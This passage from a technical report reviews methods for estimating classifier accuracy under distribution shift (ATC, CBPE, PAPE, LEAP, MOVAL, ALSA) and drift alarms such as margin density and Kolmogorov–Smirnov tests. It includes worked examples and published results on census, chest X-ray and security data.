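| Cases above the cut-off | 8 | 5 |
| Sum of their confidences | 6.80 | 3.90 |
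| Cases below the cut-off | 2 | 5 |
| Sum of their confidences | 1.15 | 2.80 |
| Correct predictions according to ATC | 8 | 5 |
| Correct predictions according to average confidence | 7.95 | 6.70 |

On the reference data, ATC's rounding adds 1.20 correct predictions above the cut-off and removes 1.15 below it, so the two changes almost cancel. On the new data, it adds 1.10 and removes 2.80, because half of the cases now lie below the cut-off.

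The average confidence, 0.67, is the better estimate if the classifier is calibrated on the new data, but the ATC estimate of 0.50 may be closer if accuracy has fallen faster than confidence. ATC implies a loss of 30 points in this example, 2.4 times the fall in average confidence. Accuracy did fall faster than confidence in the image classifiers that Su and colleagues tested, so an estimate that drops more steeply than confidence can be useful. But there is no guarantee that the drop ATC estimates will match the real one. For example, if every new case had a confidence of 0.70, ATC would estimate 100% accuracy, whatever the real accuracy was.

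### From accuracy to the confusion matrix

Accuracy is often the wrong measure for a medical classifier, because a model that calls every patch normal is 99% accurate when 1% of patches contain tumour. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) extends average confidence to other measures by estimating all four cells of the confusion matrix.

The version that Białek and colleagues tested uses the reference labels to fit a calibration mapping, a function that converts each score into the observed frequency of positives at that score, and then applies the mapping to the scores of the new cases. The mapping does not change the classifier's decisions, so it can take any shape. For example, it can turn a score of 0.55 into 0.45, in which case the positive prediction has only a 45% chance of being right.

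Suppose the ten new confidences in the example are already calibrated. The five positive predictions have confidences of 0.90, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, and the five negative ones have 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.55. Adding up the positive predictions gives 3.45 expected true positives, which leaves 1.55 false positives. The negative predictions give 3.25 true negatives and 1.75 false negatives. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 3.45 / (3.45 + 1.75) = 0.66. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, is

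$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}=\frac{6.90}{6.90+1.55+1.75}=0.68$$

For AUC, one repeats the count at every possible threshold and computes the area under the resulting curve.

CBPE depends on the calibration mapping staying valid. A mapping fitted at the reference hospital gives the wrong frequencies at the new one if the cases that share a score have changed. Białek and colleagues designed Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE) to correct for this.

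### Reweighting the reference cases

PAPE fits the calibration mapping again for every new batch, giving more weight to the reference cases that resemble the batch. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell new cases from reference cases by their inputs. Its output $h(x)$ is the probability that a case with input $x$ is new.
2. Convert this output into a weight for each reference case. With $n_{\text{ref}}$ reference cases and $n_{\text{new}}$ new ones, the weight is
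$$w(x)=\frac{n_{\text{ref}}}{n_{\text{new}}}\cdot\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}$$
3. Fit the calibration mapping to the reference scores and labels, using these weights.
4. Apply the mapping to the new scores and estimate the confusion matrix as in CBPE.

The weight estimates how much more common an input is in the new data than in the reference data. In an earlier example, two kinds of patch both had a tumour probability of 0.7, but 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second contained tumour. They were equally common in the reference data, while the new hospital had three of the second kind for each one of the first. The correct weights are therefore 0.5 for the first kind and 1.5 for the second. (With equally large sets, $h$ would be 1/3 and 0.6.) The weighted share of tumours at this score is

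$$\frac{0.5\times0.9+1.5\times0.5}{0.5+1.5}=0.60$$

This is the actual frequency at the new hospital, where CBPE would still use 0.70. PAPE's correction requires covariate shift, meaning that the relation between patch and label has not changed, so the labels of the reference patches still hold for similar patches elsewhere.

Importance weighting is a simpler method that uses the same weights but no scores. It marks each prediction on the reference cases as right or wrong and computes the weighted accuracy. Each mark is either 0 or 1, so a few heavily weighted cases can change the result substantially. PAPE replaces the marks with probabilities, which reduces some of this noise. Białek and colleagues prove that PAPE has the lower variance when there is no shift, but its variance can be higher when the shift is large.

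Developers could also prepare for many shifts in advance by making a model multicalibrated, meaning calibrated under every weighting in a chosen set. Białek and colleagues prove that such a model remains calibrated under covariate shift if the set contains the correct weighting for the new data. Otherwise, its calibration error can grow by up to the average difference between the correct weights and the closest ones in the set. But a set large enough to cover every likely shift may be impractical, and multicalibration changes the model's outputs, possibly including its decisions. PAPE instead estimates one weighting at a time and does not change the monitored model.

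### The census evaluation

Białek and colleagues presented the main test of PAPE at NeurIPS 2025. They used US census data from all 50 states to predict five things, including a person's income bracket and employment. For each state and task, they trained five types of model on 2015 data, fitted the estimation methods on 2016 data, and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018. They removed cases where there was too little reference data or the model did worse than chance, which left 959 combinations of dataset and model. These contained 36,557 chunks of 2,000 people each.

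They divided each error by the metric's standard error, which is how much the metric varies between random samples of 2,000 from the reference data. This makes stable and unstable models comparable. An average normalised error of about 0.8 is close to the best one can expect, because a chunk's actual performance varies that much by chance.

The comparison also included reverse testing and confidence optimal transport. Reverse testing trains a second model on the new inputs, using the monitored model's predictions as labels, and then tests it on the reference data. Confidence optimal transport measures how far the predicted probabilities would have to move to match the reference labels, and assumes that the share of each class has not changed.

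| Method | Normalised error for accuracy | Normalised error for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change since 2016 | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Reverse testing | 2.31 | 2.06 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 2.10 | not tested |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| DoC (regression version) | 1.13 | 2.56 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

PAPE had the lowest error on both metrics, but its advantage on accuracy is small in absolute terms. For a model that is 80% accurate, the standard error of measured accuracy on 2,000 people is 0.9 percentage points. PAPE would then be off by 0.87 points on average, CBPE by 0.97 and the assumption of no change by 1.45. Most of the census shifts were evidently mild. Białek and colleagues found the assumption of no change accurate enough when performance changed by less than two standard errors. PAPE's advantage over the others was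 larger on the chunks where performance changed a lot, which are the ones that matter for monitoring.

CBPE, importance weighting and PAPE estimated F1 much better than ATC and DoC did. Garg and colleagues developed ATC to estimate accuracy, and Białek and colleagues adapted it to F1 by choosing the cut-off so that the share of cases above it equalled the F1 score on the reference data. There is no good reason for that equality to hold on other data, and the adapted method's estimates were worse than assuming that F1 had not changed.

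They also tested the methods on eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark with larger shifts that are not necessarily covariate shifts. PAPE again did best, but its normalised error in estimating accuracy rose to 1.52, compared with 2.11 for assuming no change. The test was fairly generous because they fitted the methods on labelled data from both the original and the shifted populations, while a hospital facing a new shift would have labels only for the original population.

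### Where reweighting fails

Białek and colleagues exclude concept shift because it makes the reference labels wrong for the new data, and no weighting of the reference cases can correct them. They also exclude new cases of a kind that never occurs in the reference data, because calculating their weight would require dividing by zero.

Having very few similar reference cases is almost as bad as having none. Suppose that ten of 1,000 reference cases resemble the new data and get a weight of 50, while the other 990 get 0.5. The ten cases then hold about half the total weight, so the calibration mapping depends heavily on their labels. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the 1,000 cases carry about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones.

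High-dimensional data make this worse, because more features give a classifier more ways to tell the two sets apart. The classifier in PAPE's first step does the same job as C2ST, which separated the patches from sites 4 and 5 from the reference patches almost perfectly. If PAPE's classifier separated them as well, nearly every reference patch would get a weight close to zero, and small errors in $h$ would determine which patches counted. Białek and colleagues recommend PAPE mainly for data with few features, and they tested it on tables, not images.

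### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Flühmann and colleagues tested average-based and threshold-based estimates on three public collections of chest X-rays, each with between 112,000 and 223,000 images. On each collection they trained separate classifiers for fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. They then estimated each classifier's performance on held-out images from its own collection and on the other two collections.

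They also extended ATC and DoC to the full confusion matrix by treating positive and negative predictions separately. ATC uses a cut-off at which the share of positive predictions above it equals the positive predictive value on the reference data. A second cut-off does the same for the negative predictive value, the share of negative predictions that are right. DoC likewise uses two offsets. Multiplying each estimated predictive value by the number of positive or negative predictions on the new data gives the four cells.

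The table shows the average error on the other collections, in percentage points. The ordinary versions of ATC and DoC use the metric of interest in place of accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBPE | 6.4 | 12.4 | 47.6 | 31.4 | 7.9 |
| ATC | 6.4 | 16.0 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 5.2 |
| ATC with two cut-offs | 2.8 | 10.5 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 7.4 |
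| DoC | 6.8 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 20.1 | 6.4 |
| DoC with two offsets | 3.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 12.2 |

Treating the two kinds of prediction separately cut the error for accuracy by about half, and ATC with two cut-offs did best overall. The average error of 15 points is too large for many clinical uses, although Flühmann and colleagues conclude that their methods reliably estimated clinically relevant metrics. A true positive predictive value of 50% could easily be estimated as 35% or 65%. On held-out images from the same collection, the error was below one point, so almost all of it came from the change of collection. Flühmann and colleagues did not report the error from assuming no change in performance, so it is unclear whether the estimates were worth having.

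CBPE did much worse here than in the census evaluation, probably mainly because the two teams applied it differently. Białek and colleagues fitted a calibration mapping first, while Flühmann and colleagues used the networks' raw scores. Their CBPE estimate of the positive predictive value was 47 points off even on images from the same collection, where a fitted mapping should have removed most of the error. However, they also tried temperature scaling, including a version with a separate temperature for each class, and it did not consistently improve the estimates.

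### A false clue in the images

In a second experiment, Flühmann and colleagues gave a classifier a misleading clue by adding two vertical white bars to some X-rays, mostly ones that showed pleural effusion. In the training and reference data, 80% of the images had both effusion and bars or neither. The classifier learned to rely on the bars. The team then built test sets of 1,000 images, varying the share with both or neither from 0% to 100% while keeping the share of effusions constant.

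The classifier's performance fell as fewer images fitted the pattern. All the estimates fell too, but not far enough, so they overstated its performance. When more than 80% of the images fitted the pattern, the estimates were too low. The versions of ATC gave the closest estimates overall.

Flühmann and colleagues call this a covariate shift, but it does not fit the strict definition unless the anatomy alone determines every diagnosis. If the anatomy in an image made effusion 50% likely, white bars would raise that probability to 80% in the reference data but lower it to zero in a test set where no image fits the pattern. Because the relation between image and label has changed, reweighting the reference images, as PAPE does, would not be reliable either.

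### When the share of positives changes

Flühmann and colleagues found that all the methods they tested gave less accurate estimates under prevalence shift. They varied the share of test images with effusions from 5% to 95%, compared with 38% in the original data. The estimates were most accurate near 38% and got worse as the share rose or fell.

Calibration explains much of this. If a score of 0.8 is calibrated when half of the cases are positive, the odds that a case with that score is positive are 4 to 1. When only 10% of cases are positive, those odds shrink by a factor of nine, and only 31% of cases with that score are positive. The classifier still gives each image the same score, so its confidence is far too high for many positive predictions.

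Estimates built from the confusion matrix tracked changes in accuracy, positive predictive value and F1 best, though still with large errors. But they also wrongly showed changes in sensitivity and specificity, which do not change under prevalence shift. The ordinary versions of ATC and DoC estimated sensitivity and specificity well but positive predictive value and F1 poorly.

The earlier example of a test that flags 90% of tumour patches and 40% of normal ones shows how such errors arise. The share of flagged patches fell from 65% to 45% because the share of tumours fell from 50% to 10%. Someone who carried over the predictive values from the reference data would estimate a positive predictive value of 69% and a sensitivity of 80%, when the actual values are 20% and 90%.

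LEAP, the method that Volpi and colleagues developed for prevalence shift, carries over sensitivity and the false positive rate instead. Let $q$ be the unknown share of positives in the new data and $\gamma$ the share that the classifier flags. Then

$$q=\frac{\gamma-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity}-\text{false positive rate}}, \qquad \text{accuracy}=1+q\,(2\times\text{sensitivity}-1)-\gamma$$

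In the example, $q=(0.45-0.40)/(0.90-0.40)=0.10$ and accuracy is $1+0.10\times0.80-0.45=0.63$. The F1 score is $2q\times\text{sensitivity}/(\gamma+q)=0.33$, down from 0.78 on the reference data. With 100 new patches, the flagged share has a standard error of five percentage points, so the estimate of $q$ has a standard error of ten points. The standard error for accuracy is only three points, because errors in $q$ and $\gamma$ partly cancel.

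Volpi and colleagues tested several versions of LEAP on 29 binary and 24 multiclass datasets. From each dataset, they drew 1,000 test samples of 100 cases with randomly chosen class shares. A version with a more advanced estimate of $q$ had the lowest average error. The regression version of DoC was the strongest competitor. In binary tasks, its error stayed fairly stable as the shift grew, while ATC's increased. When the class shares had barely changed, assuming no change was often best. The intervals around both LEAP's and DoC's estimates were too narrow, and the true accuracy often fell outside them.

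The sampling procedure guaranteed pure prevalence shift, so these results show how well LEAP works when its assumption holds. Under covariate shift, the same flagged share would imply a different accuracy, and unlabelled data cannot show which assumption is right. Volpi and colleagues suggest choosing between them based on the direction of causation. Prevalence shift is plausible when the label causes the inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms, because an epidemic changes how many people are ill but not what the illness looks like.

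### A separate correction for each class

Li and others proposed separate cut-offs for positive and negative predictions in earlier work, and have since developed the idea into a software tool called MOVAL. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain why a single correction fails when some classes are rare. A network trained on such data tends to be overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. Temperature scaling with one constant can make average confidence match overall accuracy without correcting either error.

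MOVAL fits a separate temperature, offset or cut-off for each predicted class, so that the estimate for each class matches the classifier's reference performance. It applies these corrections unchanged to the new data. Li and colleagues tested this on two sets of small photographs with very unequal class sizes and on skin lesions. They trained the lesion classifier on one collection and tested it on seven others from different institutions. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, over 197 shifts in the three tasks.

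| Method | One correction for all classes | One correction per class |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| DoC | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Temperature scaling, then ATC | 4.45 | 2.93 |

The gains were larger for other metrics. The average error fell from 21.3 to 14.0 points for F1 and from 20.4 to 15.0 for sensitivity, though errors of this size are still a serious problem. The error for positive predictive value fell only from 31.2 to 27.0 points. When positives are very rare or their share has changed, Li and colleagues advise treating the estimate of positive predictive value as only a rough guide and confirming it with a small labelled sample.

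The method also helps when a classifier labels every pixel of a scan. Nearly all pixels in this task belong to the background, so a single correction mostly reflects how well the classifier recognises background. For three-dimensional scans of the brain and prostate, using a separate correction for each class cut the average F1 error from 15.4 to 4.7 points.

Li and colleagues describe the class-wise corrections as comparatively robust to prevalence shift. In their most extreme test, the new photographs came only from the two rarest of ten classes. The corrections reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for the estimate to be of much use. They say the corrections may fail when the relation between confidence and correctness changes substantially, and recommend labelling some new cases to check.

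### Reading the logits directly

A multi-class classifier computes one logit per class, then uses softmax to turn the logits into probabilities. Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) found that some regions of logit space could have higher error rates than others with the same confidence.

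The method places points, called anchors, among the logits of the reference data. Each anchor has a position, a positive or negative strength, and a rate at which its influence fades with distance. The method fits the anchors on reference cases, using the labels to mark each prediction as right or wrong. For a new case, it adds up the influence of all the anchors and applies the logistic function to get the probability that the prediction is correct. A total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −1 gives 0.27. Cases far from every anchor get the accuracy of a random guess. The estimated accuracy is the average of these probabilities over the new cases.

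The table shows the average error in percentage points on some of the datasets that Liu and colleagues used.

| New data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs, 10 classes | 6.57 | 6.44 | 2.28 | 4.18 |
| Corrupted photographs, 100 classes | 9.46 | 7.80 | 3.85 | 6.56 |
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 3.63 | 2.68 | 0.75 | 3.22 |
| Amazon reviews from a different mix of groups | 3.70 | 2.16 | 5.90 | 0.97 |
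| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 13.27 | 13.44 | 13.63 | 3.09 |
| Office objects from another image source | 38.67 | 34.47 | 41.55 | 7.77 |
| Scientific papers from later years | 9.06 | 3.67 | 25.31 | 1.30 |

ALSA was the only one of the four methods whose error stayed below ten points on every dataset. ATC did better on corrupted photographs and new ImageNet photographs, but had the highest error on the other four datasets. This fits the worked example, where ATC reacted much more strongly than average confidence. A strong reaction helps when accuracy falls faster than confidence, as it tends to under image corruption, but otherwise overstates the loss of accuracy.

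Liu and colleagues attribute ALSA's results to information that softmax discards, including the size of the logits. But ALSA measures the distance to an anchor by the angle between two vectors, which does not depend on their length. The logits (2, 1) and (4, 2) point in the same direction, so ALSA treats them identically, although softmax gives them confidences of 0.73 and 0.88. ALSA therefore loses some information that softmax keeps, even though it uses some that softmax discards. Much of its advantage may come from fitting the relation between outputs and correctness more flexibly. ALSA needs at least two logits, so it would add little for a binary classifier that produces only one.

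### Confidence and the spread of predictions

A classifier can fail by assigning almost everything to one class with high confidence. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, address this by combining confidence with dispersity, the evenness with which predictions spread across the classes. Their preferred measure starts from a table $P$ with one row of predicted probabilities for each of $n$ cases and one column for each of $k$ classes. It is the nuclear norm of this table, the sum of its singular values, scaled so that its maximum is 1:

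$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}$$

For a binary classifier, the measure is 1 if every prediction is certain and half of them go to each class. It is 0.71 if every prediction is certain but they all go to the same class, although average confidence is still 1. It is 0.50 if every probability is 0.5.

The nuclear norm helps with one of the failures in the earlier table of invented classifiers. Raising every logit by 2 reduced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.74, but CDI_M rose from 0.68 to 0.72. The nuclear norm correctly falls, but only from 0.87 to 0.85. It falls further, to 0.73, when the classes draw together and accuracy drops to 0.69. It is therefore still much more sensitive to lost confidence than to a lopsided set of predictions.

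To estimate accuracy from the nuclear norm, Deng and colleagues fitted a line between the two across many labelled test sets, such as 95 corrupted versions of the ImageNet validation photographs. On average, the line explained 98% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 89% for ATC and 86% for average confidence. To use this method, a hospital would have to create and label similar test sets, and its estimates would be reliable only if real shifts followed the same line as the artificial ones. In several of Deng and colleagues' plots, photographs and drawings from other sources lay close to the line.

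Researchers have also used these measures to rank different models on the same unlabelled data. One test compared 45 tumour classifiers on Camelyon17 patches from a hospital absent from training. Average confidence was almost useless for choosing the best model, since its rank correlation with actual accuracy was only 0.19. The correlation was 0.11 for ATC and 0.05 for DoC. The nuclear norm, which reflects the spread of predictions, was quite informative, with a correlation of 0.77.

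However, the benchmark patches are half tumour and half normal, so any model that strongly favours one class must make many errors. Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. With 1% tumour, a perfect and fully confident classifier would score 0.77, and one that confidently called every patch normal would score 0.71.

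## Raising an alarm when predictions gather near the threshold

A hospital may only need to know when to ask a pathologist to check some cases, rather than how accurate a classifier is on new data. An alarm for this purpose compares a statistic of the classifier's recent outputs with a reference value and goes off when the difference is too large. It can work even if the statistic is a poor guide to the size of the loss, as CDI_M was at site 4.

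### From output streams to a crowded middle

Lindstrom, Mac Namee and Delany (2013), in *Drift Detection using Uncertainty Distribution Divergence*, trace the idea to a 1995 text classification system that estimated its own accuracy from its outputs, so that an expert could step in when the estimate was low. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, report that in 2009 Dries and Rückert suggested running standard statistical tests on the stream of outputs instead of on every input feature. Dredze, Oates and Piatko (2010), in *We're Not in Kansas Anymore*, compared the margins of recent cases with those of reference cases. An abstract for a talk on their work, UMBC ebiquity's *Detecting Domain Shift*, gives the example of a movie review classifier that gradually starts to receive book reviews.

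Lindstrom and colleagues built a system around such a signal. Their classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary and scores each document by its distance from that boundary. They measured how much the histogram of scores in each batch of 100 documents diverged from that of the first batch after training. When the divergence raised an alarm, they labelled new documents and retrained the classifier. On one user's real email, one version of the system reached 88% accuracy (averaged over the two classes), compared with 72% without retraining, and needed labels for 42% of the emails. On a second user's email, it reached 93%, compared with 81% without retraining, and needed labels for 24%.

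A comparison of histograms also reacts when predictions move away from the threshold. In *When a Tree Falls*, Smutz and Stavrou (2016) observed predictions moving toward it. They studied a detector of malicious PDF files that consists of many decision trees and whose score is the share of trees that vote "malicious". Among 100,000 files from a real network, fewer than 2% of the harmless ones scored between 25% and 75%, and 254 of the 273 malicious ones scored above 75%. They then tested malicious files that attackers had disguised by adding features of harmless files. In six versions of this attack, between 67% and 96% of the files scored between 25% and 75%.

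Smutz and Stavrou measured agreement among the trees as twice the distance between the score and 0.5, the same quantity that Guan and Zhou later averaged in CDI_M. This measure could not detect every attack. When attackers hid a complete malicious PDF inside a harmless one, 93 of 100 files scored below 25%. The detector did not unpack the hidden file, so the features it used produced little disagreement among the trees.

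### How margin density drift detection works

Sethi and Kantardzic based an alarm on this crowding in the middle, called margin density drift detection (MD3). It tracks the share of recent cases that fall inside a fixed band around the decision boundary. For a classifier that produces probabilities, a case is in the band if $p$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75. For an SVM, the band is the margin defined by training. For classifiers that return only labels, MD3 trains an ensemble on random subsets of the features and uses the average of its votes.

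Let $S_t$ be 1 if case number $t$ is in the band and 0 otherwise. The margin density is a moving average of these values, in which older cases gradually lose weight:

$$MD_t=\lambda\,MD_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,S_t,\qquad \lambda=\frac{N-1}{N}$$

A larger $N$ gives the average a longer memory. The reference density $MD_{\text{ref}}$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ come from cross-validation: one splits the labelled training data into five parts, trains on four, measures the density on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has had its turn. The alarm goes off when

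$$|MD_t-MD_{\text{ref}}|>\theta\,\sigma_{\text{ref}}$$

Sethi and Kantardzic recommend a $\theta$ between 0 and 3 and used 2 in their experiments. Suppose the reference density is 0.10, its standard deviation is 0.03 and $N$ is 20. With $\theta = 2$, the alarm goes off when the density rises above 0.16 or falls below 0.04.

| Tumour probability of the next patch | In the band? | Calculation | Margin density |
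|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0.100 |
| 0.47 | yes | 0.95 × 0.100 + 0.05 | 0.145 |
| 0.92 | no | 0.95 × 0.145 | 0.138 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.95 × 0.138 + 0.05 | 0.181 |

With $N=20$, two ambiguous patches out of three are enough to raise an alarm, so this $N$ is far too small. With $N=500$, each ambiguous patch adds less than 0.002 to the density. If the true share of patches in the band rose from 10% to 30%, the density would take about 180 patches to reach 0.16.

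The alarm signals only suspected drift, so an expert then labels a set of new cases, usually $N$ of them. If accuracy on these cases is more than $\theta$ standard deviations below its reference value, MD3 treats the drift as confirmed and uses the same labels to retrain the classifier and compute a new reference. Otherwise it makes no further use of the labels.

### Six artificial shifts

Sethi and Kantardzic first tested margin density on small artificial datasets, with 500 training cases and 500 cases after each shift. They compared it with the Hellinger distance, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the histogram of each input feature has changed. The table shows their results for an SVM.

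| Shift | Hellinger distance | Change in margin density | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the boundary | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Toward the boundary | 0.58 | +0.42 | +0.05 |
| In one important feature | 0.33 | +0.43 | +0.19 |
| In an irrelevant feature | 0.27 | +0.02 | 0 |
| In all features at once | 0.69 | −0.05 | +0.50 |
| In tightly packed classes | 0.82 | −0.72 | +0.41 |

The first two shifts are equally large but go in opposite directions. The feature distance is the same for both, but margin density changes only when cases move toward the boundary. Margin density is therefore a much better guide to which shift matters, but not to how much it matters. The shift in one important feature changed the density by almost the same amount as the shift toward the boundary, but raised the error rate nearly four times as much.

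In the fifth shift, half of the cases become errors while the density hardly changes, because those cases land on the wrong side of the boundary and far from it. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such a drastic change rare in practice and leave it to methods that look for unfamiliar inputs. But the new subtypes that Su and colleagues tested also produced many confident errors, without any drastic change to the images.

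In the last shift, many cases start in the band because the classes are close together. Most of them then move out of the band, many to the wrong side of the threshold, so errors increase while density falls. This is why MD3 also reacts to a fall in density. A monitor that looks for predictions collapsing toward the threshold would register the same change as an improvement.

This reversal also occurred with real data. Sethi and Kantardzic took six public datasets and, halfway through each, shuffled the values of the most informative quarter of the features within one class. Accuracy was 9 to 40 points lower on the shuffled data than on the original test data. The SVM's margin density rose in three datasets and fell in the other three. MD3 responds to changes in either direction, so it detected all six shifts, with one false alarm. When the researchers shuffled the least informative quarter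 instead, accuracy barely changed and MD3 raised no alarms, while the method based on Hellinger distance raised 12.

MD3 works best when a classifier relies on many features. If only one feature drifts, it and the others pull the score in different directions, and the case ends up in the band near the threshold. A logistic regression trained to use as few features as possible lacks this safeguard. In a later test on a stream of phishing websites, MD3 with such a model raised no alarm, although other versions detected a change.

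### Labels saved on real streams

The main test used four streams of security data with real changes over time. Sethi and Kantardzic treated the first 15% of each stream as labelled training data. They compared MD3 with a classifier that was never retrained, a monitor that had every label, and the Hellinger method. The figures are percentages, and the MD3 figures are for the SVM version.

| Stream | Accuracy, never retrained | Accuracy, all labels | Accuracy, MD3 | Accuracy, Hellinger | Cases labelled, MD3 | Cases labelled, Hellinger |
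|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, first collection | 57.5 | 90.6 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Spam, second collection | 67.0 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 12.6 | 21.9 |
| Phishing websites | 86.9 | 92.9 | 91.7 | 92.8 | 5.3 | 21.3 |
| Network intrusions | 79.6 | 90.1 | 89.4 | 87.2 | 7.9 | 15.8 |

On average, MD3 needed labels for 11.2% of the cases and lost 1.3 points of accuracy compared with labelling everything. Two of its six alarms were false, compared with seven of 12 for the Hellinger method. On two further streams, the SVM version of MD3 needed labels for 13% of the cases for electricity prices and 24% for forest types.

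The reduction in labelling looks large partly because the comparison is with labelling every case. A hospital could also label a random sample. In the first spam collection, 18.9% of every 500 emails is about 95 emails, enough to measure an accuracy near 90% with a standard error of three points. The classifier's accuracy without retraining averaged 57.5%, so a random sample that size would have revealed the failure. Random sampling can also reveal failures caused by concept shift, which MD3 can miss completely. MD3 has the advantage of concentrating labels after a suspected change, when they are most useful for retraining. Sethi and Kantardzic did not test random sampling, so it is unclear how much this advantage matters.

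### Three statistics on one small batch

MD3 counts cases in a band, while CDI_M averages the margin of every case. Sethi and Kantardzic compared the two approaches on artificial data with 20 features, of which the first five were irrelevant. They trained an ensemble of decision trees, then shifted a growing number of features. With 10 features shifted, average uncertainty had risen by 0.25 although the error rate hadn't changed. Margin density first changed with 11 features shifted, and the error rate with 12. Counting cases in the band therefore avoided several false alarms, though an operator might sometimes prefer the earlier warning.

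A two-sample test is more general than either, since it checks whether two sets of outputs could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the cumulative distributions of the reference and new outputs, which give the share of outputs at or below each value. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares at any value.

The next table applies all three statistics to batches of ten invented predictions. The reference batch and the first new batch are the ones from the beginning of the report. In the second new batch, the six most confident reference predictions move closer to 0.5, to between 0.20 and 0.22 or between 0.78 and 0.80, and no decision changes. In the third, each reference probability p below 0.5 becomes 1 − p, so the classifier labels every patch as tumour.

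| | Average margin | Share between 0.25 and 0.75 | Largest gap | p-value with 10 cases per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.40 | | |
| Predictions gather near 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Confident predictions become milder | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| All predictions on the tumour side | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed. At the usual level of 0.05, the general test does not detect even the complete collapse in the first new batch, while a t-test on the margins of the same predictions gives a p-value below 0.001. Testing for one specific change makes that change much easier to detect. The harmless loss of confidence in the second batch affects the average margin but does not show up in the band. Only the general test can detect the third change, because the margins are exactly the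 same as in the reference batch. With 100 predictions per batch in the same proportions, the general test's p-value would be below 0.001 for all three new batches.

A fixed band might have shown the change at site 4 more clearly than the average margin did, because predictions that moved away from the threshold could not have cancelled out those that moved closer.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested the general approach on two ten-class collections of small images. They ran one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per class on the classifier's probabilities and divided the significance level by the number of tests. They simulated shifts such as noise, rotation, adversarial changes and missing cases from one class. Testing the classifier's probabilities worked better overall than testing the raw pixels or several compressed versions of the images. This method detected 19%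 of the shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) also test the distribution of prediction confidence for changes, paying particular attention to false alarms.

A detected change need not be harmful. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly significant difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes leaned differently. This did not noticeably harm the classifier. They also trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and detected a shift in photographs from the other side, but the classifier's accuracy didn't suffer.

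### Batch size, repeated checks and the reference

The false-alarm rate depends at least as much on how one uses a statistic as on which statistic it is. Random variation hides real changes in small batches, as it does for average confidence, while even trivial changes become statistically significant in very large ones. With two batches of 100 cases, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level requires a gap of about 0.19 between the cumulative distributions, but with two batches of 5,000, a gap of 0.03 is enough. A hospital with plenty of data should also decide how large a change matters.

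Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and a hospital runs it on a new batch every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.95^{52}$, or about 93%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) shows that the same happens when a test is repeated on a growing set of data. In the paper's simulation, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10% kept to that rate when run once at a sample size chosen in advance, but soon exceeded it when run repeatedly as data arrived, even though the data's distribution had not changed.

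One way to reduce false alarms is to require several warnings before raising an alarm. Lindstrom and colleagues set their threshold one standard deviation above the average divergence of five early batches. If the divergences were independent and normally distributed, and the threshold were exact, 16% of unchanged batches would exceed it. An alarm that required two of the last three batches to exceed the threshold would go off at 7% of checks, and one that required three of the last five would go off at 3%. The stricter rules also take longer to detect a real change.

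Another remedy is to make each check stricter, so that the false-alarm rates of all checks add up to the desired total. This makes the monitor much less sensitive. Suppose it measures the share of errors in 1,000 cases. With a single check at the 5% level, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, allows for 3.9 percentage points. If the monitor checks after every case and gives check number $i$ a share of the 5% proportional to $1/i^2$, the allowance at the thousandth case is 9.3 points.

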